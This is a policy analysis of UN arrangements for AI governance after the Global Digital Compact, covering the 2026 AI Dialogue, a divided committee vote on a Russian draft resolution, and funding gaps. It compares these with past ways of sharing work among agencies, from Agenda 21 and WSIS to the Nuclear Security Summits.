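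The AI Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, back to back with ITU's AI for Good summit. Its co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Before the meeting they proposed grouping the seven topics into clusters. On the UN website for the event, one cluster combines help for countries short of AI capacity with open-source software and open models, and another covers AI's social, economic and ethical implications. The two days also had to fit in speeches by senior politicians, so safety can have had only a few hours.

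The co-chairs published their summary in September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a blog post by Joris de Mooij, they had needed careful diplomacy to keep the support of all members, even over the choice of clusters. They reported that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The co-chairs finished in two months, which is quick for a UN document, because the summary was their own and did not need the approval of 193 governments. Governments might still be negotiating a text that required their approval, though that approval would also have given it more weight in 2027.

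### The dispute of November 2026

Four months after Geneva, Russia brought its own draft resolution on the two bodies to the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft's title expressed support for the functioning of the AI Panel and the AI Dialogue, and its text affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of non-military AI. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that the text also called for wider access to AI for developing countries and stressed the importance of preventing a few companies and states from monopolising the technology.

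The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN's press release as relayed in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian outlets report 42 abstentions and date the vote to 24 November. EconoTimes gives the 25th, the date of the press release, but it posted its story before the working day in New York had begun, so the 24th is probably right.

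The opponents gave different reasons:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance.
- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
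- Britain said the vote itself showed that there was no consensus.

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against, while Brazil, China and India voted in favour. Russia replied that its text created no duplicate processes, and its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of using tricks to delay important decisions. Cuba said that developing countries needed a real role in making AI and setting its rules.

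The European objection is the most persuasive of these. Members had already decided who should lead the search for common priorities, and the two co-chairs had been in office for less than six weeks. A resolution that stated some of those priorities in advance would make their job harder, even if it created no new body. Mexico seems to have shared this concern, since it voted for the draft but asked members to respect existing mandates. Russia is right that the Assembly may pass as many resolutions on AI as it likes, and that many poorer countries want the access the draft called for. But the draft's sponsors began with a disputed list of priorities, and they lacked the neutral standing that the Assembly's President had given resolution 79/325.

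Zambia abstained because, as its delegate pointed out, nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second AI Dialogue. This objection deserves more attention than it got. Members had left that cost to donors in 2025, and the objection suggests that donors have not covered it.

Members created the two bodies in August 2025, chose experts in February 2026, and voted in November on Russia's description of what the bodies are for. These were different questions, so support for the bodies has not collapsed from consensus to 79 votes. The EU and Japan can support the AI Panel and oppose Russia's text. Recorded votes were also common that day, when the committee voted on 12 of its 13 drafts. Still, 57 votes against is a serious split, since the trade resolution drew only three.

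The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December 2026 and had not voted on it by the start of that month. The Assembly normally adopts this committee's texts in bulk. In 2024 it adopted 39 of them in a single day, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions*. The Russian draft will pass if governments vote as they did in committee.

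### The fund for AI capacity

Governments' third AI request in the Compact was softer than the other two. They asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity and submit them to the Assembly by September 2025. He was to take into account a global fund that his advisory body on AI had recommended.

The proposed fund would collect money and in-kind donations from governments and companies. Euronews (2024) reported that it could then offer poorer countries training, computing time, models and data sets below market prices. In the Compact, members only asked the Secretary-General to propose options for them to consider, although Euronews wrote that the Compact called on governments and companies to contribute to the fund.

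Members adopted resolution 79/325 at the end of the session in which they were to receive those options. The resolution did not create a fund, but took the much smaller step of encouraging donors to support the AI Panel and the AI Dialogue, for example by paying for travel. That provision does not help a ministry that needs computing power to evaluate a model in its own language.

The fund matters for safety because governments that cannot test models have to rely on what developers or other governments tell them. It also matters politically, because the Group of 77 insisted on capacity-building when it accepted the 2025 compromise, and China urged the AI Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" when its experts were appointed. If little money follows, states will keep voting for texts like Russia's.

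### What is due in 2027

The second AI Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs. The AI Panel has to present its annual report at the Dialogue, ten months after its preliminary report.

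The co-chairs' harder task is reaching the common understandings, which are meant to feed into the high-level review of the Compact in September 2027. Members set no date for finishing them and did not say whether agreeing on them requires every government's consent. If it does in practice, the United States can keep safety out of the text as easily as Russia or China can. The co-chairs could seek agreement on a short list of modest points, such as what counts as a serious AI incident, and record the disagreements separately.

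The Swiss summit falls between these two dates. A government that wants the UN to take up a promise from the summit could raise the subject in New York in May, get it into the summit text in June and bring it to the Compact's review in September. The schedule is tight, but the ambassadors who prepare the review will already be dealing with AI.

At the review, members may also decide whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference. The draft of 4 June 2025 required that the bodies "shall be reviewed", but under the final text the Assembly "may" consider the question. Neither body has an end date, so if members do nothing, the AI Dialogue can keep meeting every year and the AI Panel's experts can serve until their three-year terms end in early 2029.

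### How long it took, and which parts worked

| Date | Step | Months since the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2024 | Members adopt the Compact | 0 |
| 17 January 2025 | First consultation on the two bodies | 4 |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | 11 |
| February 2026 | Assembly appoints the AI Panel | 17 |
| July 2026 | Preliminary report; AI Dialogue in Geneva | 21 |
| September 2026 | Co-chairs' summary | 24 |
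| 3–4 May 2027 | AI Dialogue in New York | 31 |
| September 2027 | Review of the Compact | 36 |

About 21 months passed between the Compact's promise and the Panel's first report. Agreeing the resolution took eleven months, selecting the experts between five and six, and producing the report about five. The OECD needed about fifteen months for the G7's reporting system, with far fewer members to satisfy. A sponsor who wants to save time at the UN could look at the first stage, where nearly four months passed before the first consultation and two more before delegates had a full draft. If the Compact's sponsors had attached draft terms of reference in September 2024, members might have agreed the resolution by spring 2025, though they might also have refused to discuss the terms before the Compact was settled.

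The best parts of the mandate are its administrative details. Member states fixed the number of experts, chose the cities and events where the AI Dialogue would meet, and named the official who had to make each appointment. All of this happened as ordered, despite the UN's cash shortage and opposition from its largest contributor. Holding the Dialogue alongside an existing conference must have helped, because ITU was already bringing thousands of people to Geneva that week.

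Members' decision to make the AI Panel "non-prescriptive" also seems to have worked, since it meant most governments had little to fear from the appointments. But it also means the experts cannot recommend what to do about the dangers they describe, and no other body has the job of turning their findings into proposals.

The funding arrangements have worked least well. Existing staff sifted 2,600 applications and organised a large meeting, so the launch went ahead "within existing resources". But an annual routine may not attract as much effort as a launch, and the AI Panel's next report will have to cover another year of research with no guaranteed staff. Zambia has already pointed to the gap in funding for participants. If members want to fix either problem at the Compact's review in September 2027, they will have until 1 December to get a costed draft to the Fifth Committee, and the first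 new posts could start in 2028.

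## Sharing a task among UN bodies: the record since 1992

Members named no lead office for the AI Panel or the AI Dialogue, so UN officials divided the work themselves. ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's office formed a joint secretariat. According to ITU's *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2026), ODET coordinates support for the AI Panel, while ITU and UNESCO took on the AI Dialogue. ITU described its Dialogue role with UNESCO as being for the first session, so the four offices may have to decide again who takes it on before the meeting in New York.

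Few summit outcomes fit inside one agency. Since the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, the UN has mostly used four arrangements to divide them up:

- A lead agency follows up the whole outcome and asks others for help.
- A task manager looks after one chapter of the summit's text and collects information from every agency that works on it.
- A facilitator brings together the governments, companies and agencies interested in one theme.
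- A network has many agencies as equal members, usually with a small secretariat to prepare its meetings and joint products.

Under all these arrangements, each agency still takes orders only from its own members. The arrangements differ mainly in whether governments know whom to ask when the work is late.

### One agency in the lead

A lead agency suits a summit with a single subject. At the World Food Summit in Rome in 1996, governments promised to halve the number of undernourished people by 2015. They left the monitoring to a committee at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN agency for farming and food, and in 1999 FAO began publishing a regular report on the number. FAO estimated that it fell from about a billion in the early 1990s to about 795 million by 2015, so governments missed the target.

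FAO could not make governments keep the promise, but anyone who wanted to check progress had a single figure to follow and a single agency to contact. In 2012, FAO changed its method, and its estimate of the number of hungry people in the early 1990s rose by roughly 150 million. The revision may have been good science, but an agency that both leads the work and measures it will always face suspicion when it changes the baseline.

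### Agenda 21 and its task managers

In Rio, governments adopted Agenda 21, a 40-chapter programme on the environment and development. The heads of the UN agencies set up a joint committee and appointed task managers for the main subjects. For example, FAO took forests, farming and mountains, WHO took health, and UNESCO took education. Each task manager asked the other agencies what they were doing and drafted a report for the new UN Commission on Sustainable Development, where governments reviewed progress every year.

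This worked reasonably well as a reporting system, but a task manager had no money to offer other agencies and could not make them change their plans. The summit's secretariat had estimated that carrying out Agenda 21 in developing countries would cost more than $600 billion a year, including about $125 billion from abroad in grants or cheap loans. Instead, aid from rich countries fell from 0.34 per cent of their national income in 1992 to 0.27 per cent in 1995. At the General Assembly's review in 1997, governments acknowledged that the overall trends were worse than in 1992. The task managers were hardly to blame, since better coordination would not have replaced the missing aid.

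Around 2000, the heads of the UN agencies abolished the task managers' committee as part of a wider reorganisation. They later set up networks for some of the same subjects, including UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans. The Joint Inspection Unit evaluated UN-Oceans in 2012, when the network had no staff or budget, and recommended clearer terms of reference and dedicated support. The Assembly approved new terms the following year, and the UN's ocean law division now coordinates the network. All three networks were still submitting progress reports in October 2025, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025).

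### Facilitators for the information society

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, is the closest precedent for dividing up an AI summit's work. It dealt with a fast-moving technology that private companies mostly built and owned, and several UN agencies already had a claim to it. In Geneva, governments adopted a plan with eleven themes, which the UN calls action lines. In the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) they declared it "time to move from principles to action", and they attached a table of agencies for each theme. It survives in two copies on ITU's website:

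| Theme | Agencies listed |
|---|---|
| Role of governments and others in promoting the technology | Economic and Social Council, UN regional commissions, ITU |
| Infrastructure | ITU |
| Access to information and knowledge | ITU, UNESCO |
| Capacity building | UNDP, UNESCO, ITU, UNCTAD (the UN's trade and development body) |
| Confidence and security | ITU |
| Enabling environment, such as laws and regulation | ITU, UNDP, regional commissions, UNCTAD |
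| Applications, such as e-health and e-government | Two to six agencies for each of eight applications |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | UNESCO |
| Media | UNESCO |
| Ethics | UNESCO, Economic and Social Council |
| International and regional cooperation | Regional commissions, UNDP, ITU, UNESCO, Economic and Social Council |

The list names a single agency for only four of the eleven themes, and ITU appears under eight. Its heading describes the agencies only as "possible" moderators or facilitators, and a note in the copy that includes all eleven themes (ITU) describes the list as "indicative and non-exhaustive".

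Some negotiators had wanted stronger wording. A draft in ITU's archive would have asked the agencies to "coordinate" the themes and given ITU a "leading managerial role". The final text gave ITU, UNESCO and UNDP only "leading facilitating roles", according to ITU's *Terms of reference for the work of Leading Facilitating Agencies (LFA)*. The softer wording probably made agreement easier, because no agency had to accept another as its manager.

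The agencies then had to work out what a facilitator was. According to ITU, they met in Geneva on 24 February 2006 with some 132 participants from governments, companies and other organisations, and afterwards revised the facilitators' terms of reference. They also reduced some of the overlap. The United Nations' later list, *WSIS Action Lines and Facilitators*, separates leads from co-facilitators. For example, UNESCO leads on access to information, which it had shared with ITU. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs leads on the role of governments, although the Tunis table did not mention the department.

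A facilitator's job today is to promote coordination, encourage people to take part, report on progress and present a road map at the annual WSIS Forum, according to ITU's *Action Line Facilitators*. Since 2006, the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS) has tried to keep the agencies' work consistent. It has 31 members and 17 observers, and ITU is its permanent secretariat.

Governments supervise all this through the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a 43-member body under the Economic and Social Council. Every year the Commission discussed a report by the Secretary-General and drafted a resolution for the Council. This kept the summit's promises on the agenda for two decades, but the Commission could not give a facilitator more staff or take money away from one that did little. In December 2025 members changed this annual review to every two years.

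### What the ten-year and twenty-year reviews found

The General Assembly reviewed the summit's results in December 2015 and again in December 2025. In 2015 it noted that mobile phone subscriptions had risen from 2.2 billion to 7.1 billion in a decade, and that about 3.2 billion people, or 43 per cent of the world's population, were online. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) reports that internet use rose from just over 15 per cent in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025, and that more than 93 per cent of people lived in areas with 4G coverage.

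The gaps were still wide:

| Share of people using the internet in 2025 | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| High-income and low-income countries | 94% | 23% |
| Urban and rural areas | Almost 85% | 58% |
| Men and women | Almost 77% | 71% |

The Assembly also wrote that a third of the world's population still had no access to the internet, which is not quite consistent with 74 per cent using it.

Hundreds of millions of people went online mostly because phones became cheap and companies built networks to sell them data, not because of the facilitators' work. The Assembly attributed the growth in investment to expanding markets, new technology and new kinds of service, and called private investment critically important.

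The UN bodies' own contribution is easier to see in their smaller activities. They have held a forum every year, and ITU has kept a database that listed more than 2,600 projects soon after the Tunis summit, according to a United Nations report. ITU's statistics may be the most valuable of these, since without them governments could not compare internet use in rich and poor countries.

The reviews do not rank the eleven themes or identify which facilitators did well. The Assembly welcomed all the facilitators' efforts and called the Tunis arrangements "a sound foundation". It then asked them for "targeted and result-oriented" road maps with possible targets and indicators. This request came twenty years after the facilitators took on their themes, and it suggests that many had been reporting on activities without saying what they were meant to achieve.

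At Tunis, governments asked the Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum, where officials, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss how to run the internet. The Forum cannot make decisions, but it has had its own small, donor-funded secretariat from the start, and people have set up more than 170 similar national, regional and youth forums. In December 2025 the Assembly made the Forum permanent. However, it is easier for a discussion forum to succeed than for a service that has to work every day.

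### Tasks without money

Funding was the weakest part of the Tunis arrangement. Governments told each agency to act within its own mandate and approved resources, so a facilitator received no post or budget line for its theme. This hardly affected ITU's work on infrastructure, which its members already funded, but it mattered much more for a subject such as the use of technology for the environment, where the table listed six agencies and each could reasonably wait for the other five to act. Supporters also launched a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund to help poorer countries, but it raised little and closed within a few years.

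Members wrote most of the new tasks in the same way in December 2025. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* quotes the ones that concern UNGIS, and the resolution contains others:

| Task | Who is to do it | When | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint road map for the summit's outcomes and the Global Digital Compact | UNGIS | 2026 | "Within existing mandates and resources" |
| Recommendations on finance for digital development | ITU, with a task force | 2027 | "Within existing resources" |
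| A road map for each theme | The facilitators | 2027 | Existing resources |
| A survey of AI training across the UN, and steps to fill the gaps | Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | July 2026 | Existing UN capacities |
| A permanent Internet Governance Forum | Department of Economic and Social Affairs | From December 2025 | "Appropriate staffing and resources", through the usual budget procedure |

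Members named a responsible body and a year for most of these tasks, an improvement on 2005. But only the Forum received a promise of staff, and members still had to wait for the Secretary-General's proposal on how to fund it. ITU received no money for the second task, a study of the shortage of funding for digital development.

The agencies also have less spare capacity than they did. FICSA's *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management*, an account of a 2026 inter-agency meeting by a federation of staff associations, reports that the UN system's workforce shrank by roughly 12 per cent between 2024 and 2025. In a survey, 74 per cent of responding organisations expected to change their programmes in 2026. Some were narrowing their focus to core mandates and scaling back cross-cutting work. A shared task on AI is the kind of work that an agency drops first, because its members seldom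 ask about it.

### The committees that coordinate AI

UN organisations coordinate their AI work through CEB, where their heads meet. Under it, senior officials from bodies including the World Bank and the Universal Postal Union align their work in the High-level Committee on Programmes. The Committee works by agreement, and some governments want to keep it that way. In a United Nations (2025) record of a debate on CEB's work, one delegation objected to imposing system-wide approaches on an organisation without its governing body's consent.

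The Committee usually assigns a subject to a temporary group. In October 2020 it set up the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, led by ITU and UNESCO. The UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* summarises the group's terms of reference, which were mostly about the UN itself. The group was to help organisations share information, build their own AI skills and cooperate in training officials in member states. Its tasks did not include testing models or tracking incidents.

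The group produced three main things in five years:

- Ten principles for the ethical use of AI within the UN system, which CEB endorsed in September 2022.
- A white paper on AI governance, which the Committee approved in March 2024. It examined which UN institutions and existing rules might serve as models, and the group offered it to the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.
- The AI Resource Hub, a searchable public list of AI projects across the UN system. It had over 700 entries in October 2025 and over 800 by the following March, according to ITU.

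The first two are useful documents, although it is hard to tell how far UN organisations follow the principles. The Hub could save a sponsor some weeks of research. It also resembles the project database that ITU helped to build for the information society summit. A list is the easiest product for fifty organisations to agree on, because each can appear in it without giving anything up.

The best count of UN bodies with AI projects is 53, the number that contributed to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), six of them for the first time. Figures for the working group's membership are less consistent. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* puts it at over 50. A March 2026 paper for ITU's Council puts it at over 60, and another paper eleven days later puts it at over 40, which may be an earlier figure. The projects range from advice for small farmers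 in Lesotho to a chatbot that answers questions about personnel rules, so these counts give little idea of how much work is under way.

### A group without a parent

In October 2025 the High-level Committee on Programmes ended the working group's mandate on procedural grounds, because the Committee's groups are supposed to be temporary and to deal with coordination inside the UN. Its chair, on guidance from the head of CEB, had told members at the previous session that the group would not continue. Between the two sessions, however, the General Assembly named the group in resolution 79/325 as a source of support for the AI Panel and the AI Dialogue.

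Most members of the Committee still wanted somebody to coordinate AI. According to the UN Chief Executives Board, they strongly supported a proposal by ITU and UNESCO to turn the group into a separate body with new terms of reference. Eleven weeks later the Assembly also gave the group the survey of AI training. It wanted the group to set up a fellowship for government officials and research programmes too, and to report to the first AI Dialogue less than seven months later.

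ITU now calls the group a "stable institutional coordination mechanism", with ITU and UNESCO as its chairs and secretariat. The group benefits from no longer having to request an extension every year, but the extensions had also been useful. When the Committee granted a final twelve months in October 2024, it asked for a limited number of practical outputs in that time, including the Hub. ITU and UNESCO now have more freedom to set the group's pace, and a government that finds it slow has no obvious place to complain except in their governing bodies.

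### Three coordinators for one subject

The working group is not the only candidate for the job. In its December 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly described three bodies in ways that overlap:

| Body | Its role in the resolution | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| ODET | To "facilitate" coordination across the UN system on digital cooperation | The UN Secretariat |
| UNGIS | "The" mechanism for coherent policy and coordinated programmes on digital matters | A rotating chair, with ITU as secretariat |
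| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | To survey AI training and fill the gaps | ITU and UNESCO |

AI is a digital matter, so any of the three could claim a new AI task. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that many of the discussions in 2025 were about the overlap between the older summit's arrangements and the Global Digital Compact. Member states responded by requesting a joint road map.

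There is a case for leaving the overlap alone, because ITU helps to run two of the bodies and works with ODET in the joint secretariat for the AI Panel, so the same few officials can sort out many problems among themselves. Members also avoid a fight over which body should be in charge. But this arrangement depends on those officials getting on with each other, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is responsible.

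ODET is in a difficult position because it never got most of the coordination staff Guterres requested. Its clearest success so far has been with the AI Panel, where it has a specific job and the other offices support it.

### Who has checked whether it works

There appears to be no independent evaluation of how the UN coordinates its work on AI. The Joint Inspection Unit is the obvious body to carry one out, since it can examine 28 organisations at once. None of the six reports it issued in 2025 was on this subject, and neither are any of the 13 reviews planned for 2026 (Joint Inspection Unit, 2026). The closest are reviews of digital transformation and data governance, which mainly concern how organisations manage their own technology and information.

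The same report shows that ITU had implemented 40.3 per cent of the Unit's recommendations from 2017 to 2024 that it had accepted, the lowest rate of all 28 organisations. UNESCO had implemented 79.9 per cent, and the overall rate was 81.2 per cent. These recommendations cover matters such as budgeting and staff health, and ITU was still working on many of them, so its rate does not measure how well it coordinates work on AI. A government that wants ITU to lead a shared task could still reasonably ask it for firm dates.

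### The reviews of coordination in 2026

Governments have also been discussing a wider review. The first draft of what became resolution 80/251, from January 2026, proposed that the presidents of the General Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and the Security Council examine existing coordination and oversight bodies, consult the Secretary-General and send members their recommendations by 31 December 2026 (IISD, 2026). An IISD article on the revised draft (2026) mentions a section on system-wide coordination but not the presidents' review. A sponsor should therefore check that the adopted resolution includes the review before relying on it.

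The draft covered "intergovernmental" mechanisms, meaning bodies made up of governments. On a plain reading, it would include the Commission on Science and Technology for Development but leave out the working group on AI and UNGIS, whose members are UN organisations. The presidents would also have had a practical problem, because the Security Council presidency changes every month, so several people in turn would have had to take part, and the deadline falls on Guterres's last day in office.

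Two other exercises are easy to confuse with this one. Guterres proposed a review of global coordination bodies in his September 2025 report on reform, and the High-level Committee on Programmes offered to contribute to it. IISD (2026) reported that the Assembly had completed its periodic review of the Economic and Social Council.

ITU is promoting a different remedy, a reform project called Expertise-on-Demand that it leads with UNDP. The project is meant to send specialists from the agencies to UN teams in individual countries. ITU argues that using agencies' existing skills in this way can prevent duplicate mandates in the Secretariat. That is sensible where an agency has the skill, though ITU would also gain if members gave ODET fewer digital tasks.

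### Which division of labour has worked best

The best results have come when one office was responsible for a specific product with a deadline, other agencies contributed, and someone had paid time to finish it. In October 2024, for example, the High-level Committee on Programmes set up a team on organised crime. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime led the 23-member team, which presented a draft approach with a list of joint actions a year later. The AI Panel's secretariat also fits this description, with ODET leading and a report due in July 2026.

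The facilitator model has kept people involved but has done less well at getting things finished. Close to 50 UN entities still take part in the WSIS process, and they might have left if ITU had been put in command. The model may be good enough for a broad aim such as spreading internet access, where companies do most of the work anyway, but it is a poor choice for a task that fails if one person forgets to do it.

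The evidence for this ranking is fair on whether documents and meetings appeared on time, which is easy to check, but weak on whether the work changed anything. There are only a handful of cases, and the agencies involved wrote most of the accounts. Lead agencies also tend to get the tasks they already wanted, which would make the model look better than it is.

Governments could improve the evidence with little effort. Four of the Tunis themes started with one agency and seven with several. If the road maps due in 2027 contain real indicators, the Joint Inspection Unit could compare the two groups to see whether sharing a theme slowed the work.

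## Tasks handed over by summits outside the UN: nuclear security and the G20

The summits at Rio and Tunis were UN meetings, so the agencies that had to follow them up could help prepare them. Two other series of summits are more like the AI summits, because leaders met outside any organisation. Four summits from 2010 to 2016 dealt with keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, and leaders then tried to pass the work to five existing bodies. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, have handed over work on bank regulation and corporate tax in a similar way, with better results.

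### What countries pledged on nuclear security

Barack Obama hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010. Others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016, and 53 countries took part in the series. The summits dealt mainly with highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb. Terrorists almost certainly couldn't produce either, so the best protection is to guard existing stocks or get rid of them.

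Countries made two kinds of pledge at the nuclear security summits. A "house gift" was a promise by one country, such as Mexico's to convert its research reactor to fuel that cannot be used in a bomb. A "gift basket" was a promise by a group of countries to take the same steps, often going further than all the participants would accept. Neither needed everyone's agreement. The organisers expected leaders to bring specific pledges, and the summits were only two years apart.

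*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts more than 935 commitments over the six years, an average of 18 per country. Governments kept most of the early ones. About 60 per cent of the national commitments from 2010 were complete after a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By March 2012, about 80 per cent of the 67 commitments were complete, according to *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012).

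The trackers relied mostly on governments' own progress reports. Governments had rejected a common reporting form before the Seoul summit, so each chose what to include. Kutchesfahani and colleagues recorded which countries joined each gift basket, but not how far each country carried it out. Their country profiles also list training courses alongside the removal of bomb material, so the total of 935 is a poor measure of how much safer people became.

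The physical results are easier to trust. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) reports that fifteen countries gave up their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material. Mexico and Ukraine did so in March 2012, and Hungary in November 2013. These fifteen countries account for only about half of the fall that advocates of the summits often cite, from more than 50 countries with such material to 22 in 2018. The United States and others had been removing it since long before 2010.

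The summits also helped bring a treaty amendment into force. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally covered material in international transport. In 2005 its members agreed an amendment extending it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage, but 101 countries had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect. The number of ratifications rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, and the amendment took effect in May 2016.

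### The five action plans

By 2016 leaders were tired of the summits. In the communiqué of the last Nuclear Security Summit (2016), they ended the process "in this format" and resolved to carry out five action plans "on a voluntary basis". Each plan supported one body:

- the UN;
- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based organisation for nuclear energy and safeguards;
- INTERPOL, through which national police forces cooperate;
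- the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a group of countries, led jointly by the United States and Russia, that runs exercises and trains officials;
- the Global Partnership, a group of donor countries, created by the G8 in 2002, that pays for projects to secure dangerous weapons and materials.

The participants could not give orders to any of these bodies. The IAEA, for example, had about 170 members, more than three times the number of countries at the summits. The participants therefore promised to use their votes and influence within these bodies. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Action Plan in Support of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016), 26 of the 40 numbered points are promises to "advocate" something through the IAEA's decision-making bodies, often that the agency continue its existing work.

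This was the correct procedure, but the participants gave none of the 40 points a date, a budget or a lead country. Trevor Findlay, a specialist on the IAEA, called the result "more wish list than action plan" in the Belfer Center's *The Nuclear Security Summit and the IAEA*. He noted that the IAEA received no new powers or specific new funding.

The most detailed account of what happened next is *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans*, in which the Harvard researchers Roth and Bunn examined all five plans nearly four years later.

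| Body | How it took up the plan | What was done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Circulated the group pledges; otherwise worked from its own members' decisions | Guidance, workshops and peer reviews, at about the earlier rate | A stronger role and more money |
| UN | Mostly continued existing work | A meeting on the nuclear terrorism convention in December 2017 | New nuclear security tasks; any visible rise in donations |
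| INTERPOL | Used it as a road map | Training, analysis of smuggling, help with investigations | An online course, left unfinished |
| Global Initiative | Continued in its three existing working groups | Exercises and workshops | Much work on protecting nuclear facilities |
| Global Partnership | Took up parts of it in working groups | Projects with tens of millions of dollars in planned spending | A rapid fund, new members, a higher profile with G7 leaders |

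INTERPOL made the most of its plan. The drafters had worked closely with INTERPOL staff, so the plan matched what the staff already hoped to do, and the staff could show it to others as proof of high-level support. It's hard to know how much they would have done without the plan. Much of the evidence comes from INTERPOL officials, and the programme was small, with about 30 staff. Still, the example suggests that a summit host should talk to the people who will do the work before leaders sign anything.

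The IAEA's members had already created a mandate for nuclear security without amending its founding statute, which took effect in 1957 and does not contain the term. *The IAEA's Role in Nuclear Security Since 2016* (Findlay, 2019) describes how members gradually accepted the work through resolutions and instructions from the IAEA's board. By then the responsible division had 80 to 100 staff. The summit countries could therefore build on existing authority and work with people who knew the subject.

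They nevertheless failed to get the plan as a whole into the IAEA's programme. Roth and Bunn report that some members who had not been invited to the summits did not want the summits' decisions to drive the IAEA's work. The IAEA's General Conference mentioned the summits only briefly in its yearly resolutions. The division's spending fell from €38 million in 2016–2017 to €24 million in 2018–2019.

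A more favourable account, in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), credits summit pledges with consistently increasing the IAEA's nuclear security funding and raising the status of its office. The two accounts are compatible if the funding grew while leaders were still meeting. That would be a reason not to expect donors' enthusiasm to outlast the summit where they announced it.

UN Security Council resolution 1540 had already required every government with nuclear weapons or weapons-usable material to keep them under "appropriate effective" security, but this legal duty had little effect on how states guarded their material. According to Roth and Bunn, nobody had defined what made security appropriate or effective, and members had given the resolution's expert panel neither the authority nor the resources to judge. When the Council reviewed the resolution in December 2016, it added no nuclear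 security work.

### Who followed up the nuclear plans

In a joint statement reproduced in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2016), the summit participants asked a Nuclear Security Contact Group to succeed the summits, meeting once a year alongside the IAEA's General Conference to promote and assess the implementation of summit commitments. Countries that had not attended the summits could join. Forty governments, including China and India but not Russia, supported the group's principles in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 24 October 2016 Received From the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016).

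William Tobey, a former American nuclear official, listed the Contact Group, voluntary pledges and progress reports among the innovations that would "likely endure" (Tobey 2016, *Descending From the Summit*). The group held regular discussions for a few years, chaired by different countries in turn. Roth and Bunn considered it perhaps the most useful forum left, but found that it worked slowly without a summit deadline or access to leaders. Neakrase writes that it struggled to keep senior officials involved and became dormant during the pandemic.

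Some of the gift baskets have done better. The IAEA circulated 11 of them as official documents that other countries could join. Most attracted little further interest, but three still produce meetings and practical cooperation. Each is led by one or two countries: Belgium and the United States on insider threats, the United Kingdom on transport, and Norway on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium. This meant that nobody had to run the whole agenda and that an ambassador in Vienna could find out whom to contact. A symposium on insider threats in March 2024 drew participants from more than 50 countries.

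The amended convention has also kept people working on nuclear security, because it required a review conference five years after the amendment took effect. The conference took place in 2022, a year late and soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the parties still adopted a document by consensus. A majority then asked for another conference, due in 2027. Some of the governments behind the 2016 plans, including the United States, had earlier been reluctant to support any conference after the first. They would probably have let the subject drop if further work had depended on a summit declaration.

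### The slowdown after 2016

Only two countries have given up their weapons-usable nuclear material since 2016, according to Neakrase. They are presumably Ghana and Nigeria, since Roth and Bunn report that the IAEA helped with removals there. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, publishes an index that scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material. In 2023 the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time since the index began, by 2.5 points, according to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*.

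There are other signs of decline. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, reports that the IAEA carried out three peer reviews of nuclear security in 2024, compared with the record six that Findlay counted in 2016. Holgate, who led the American preparations for the summits, also writes that the number of donors to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund is falling. In 2024 ministers at the IAEA's nuclear security conference failed for the first time to agree on a declaration.

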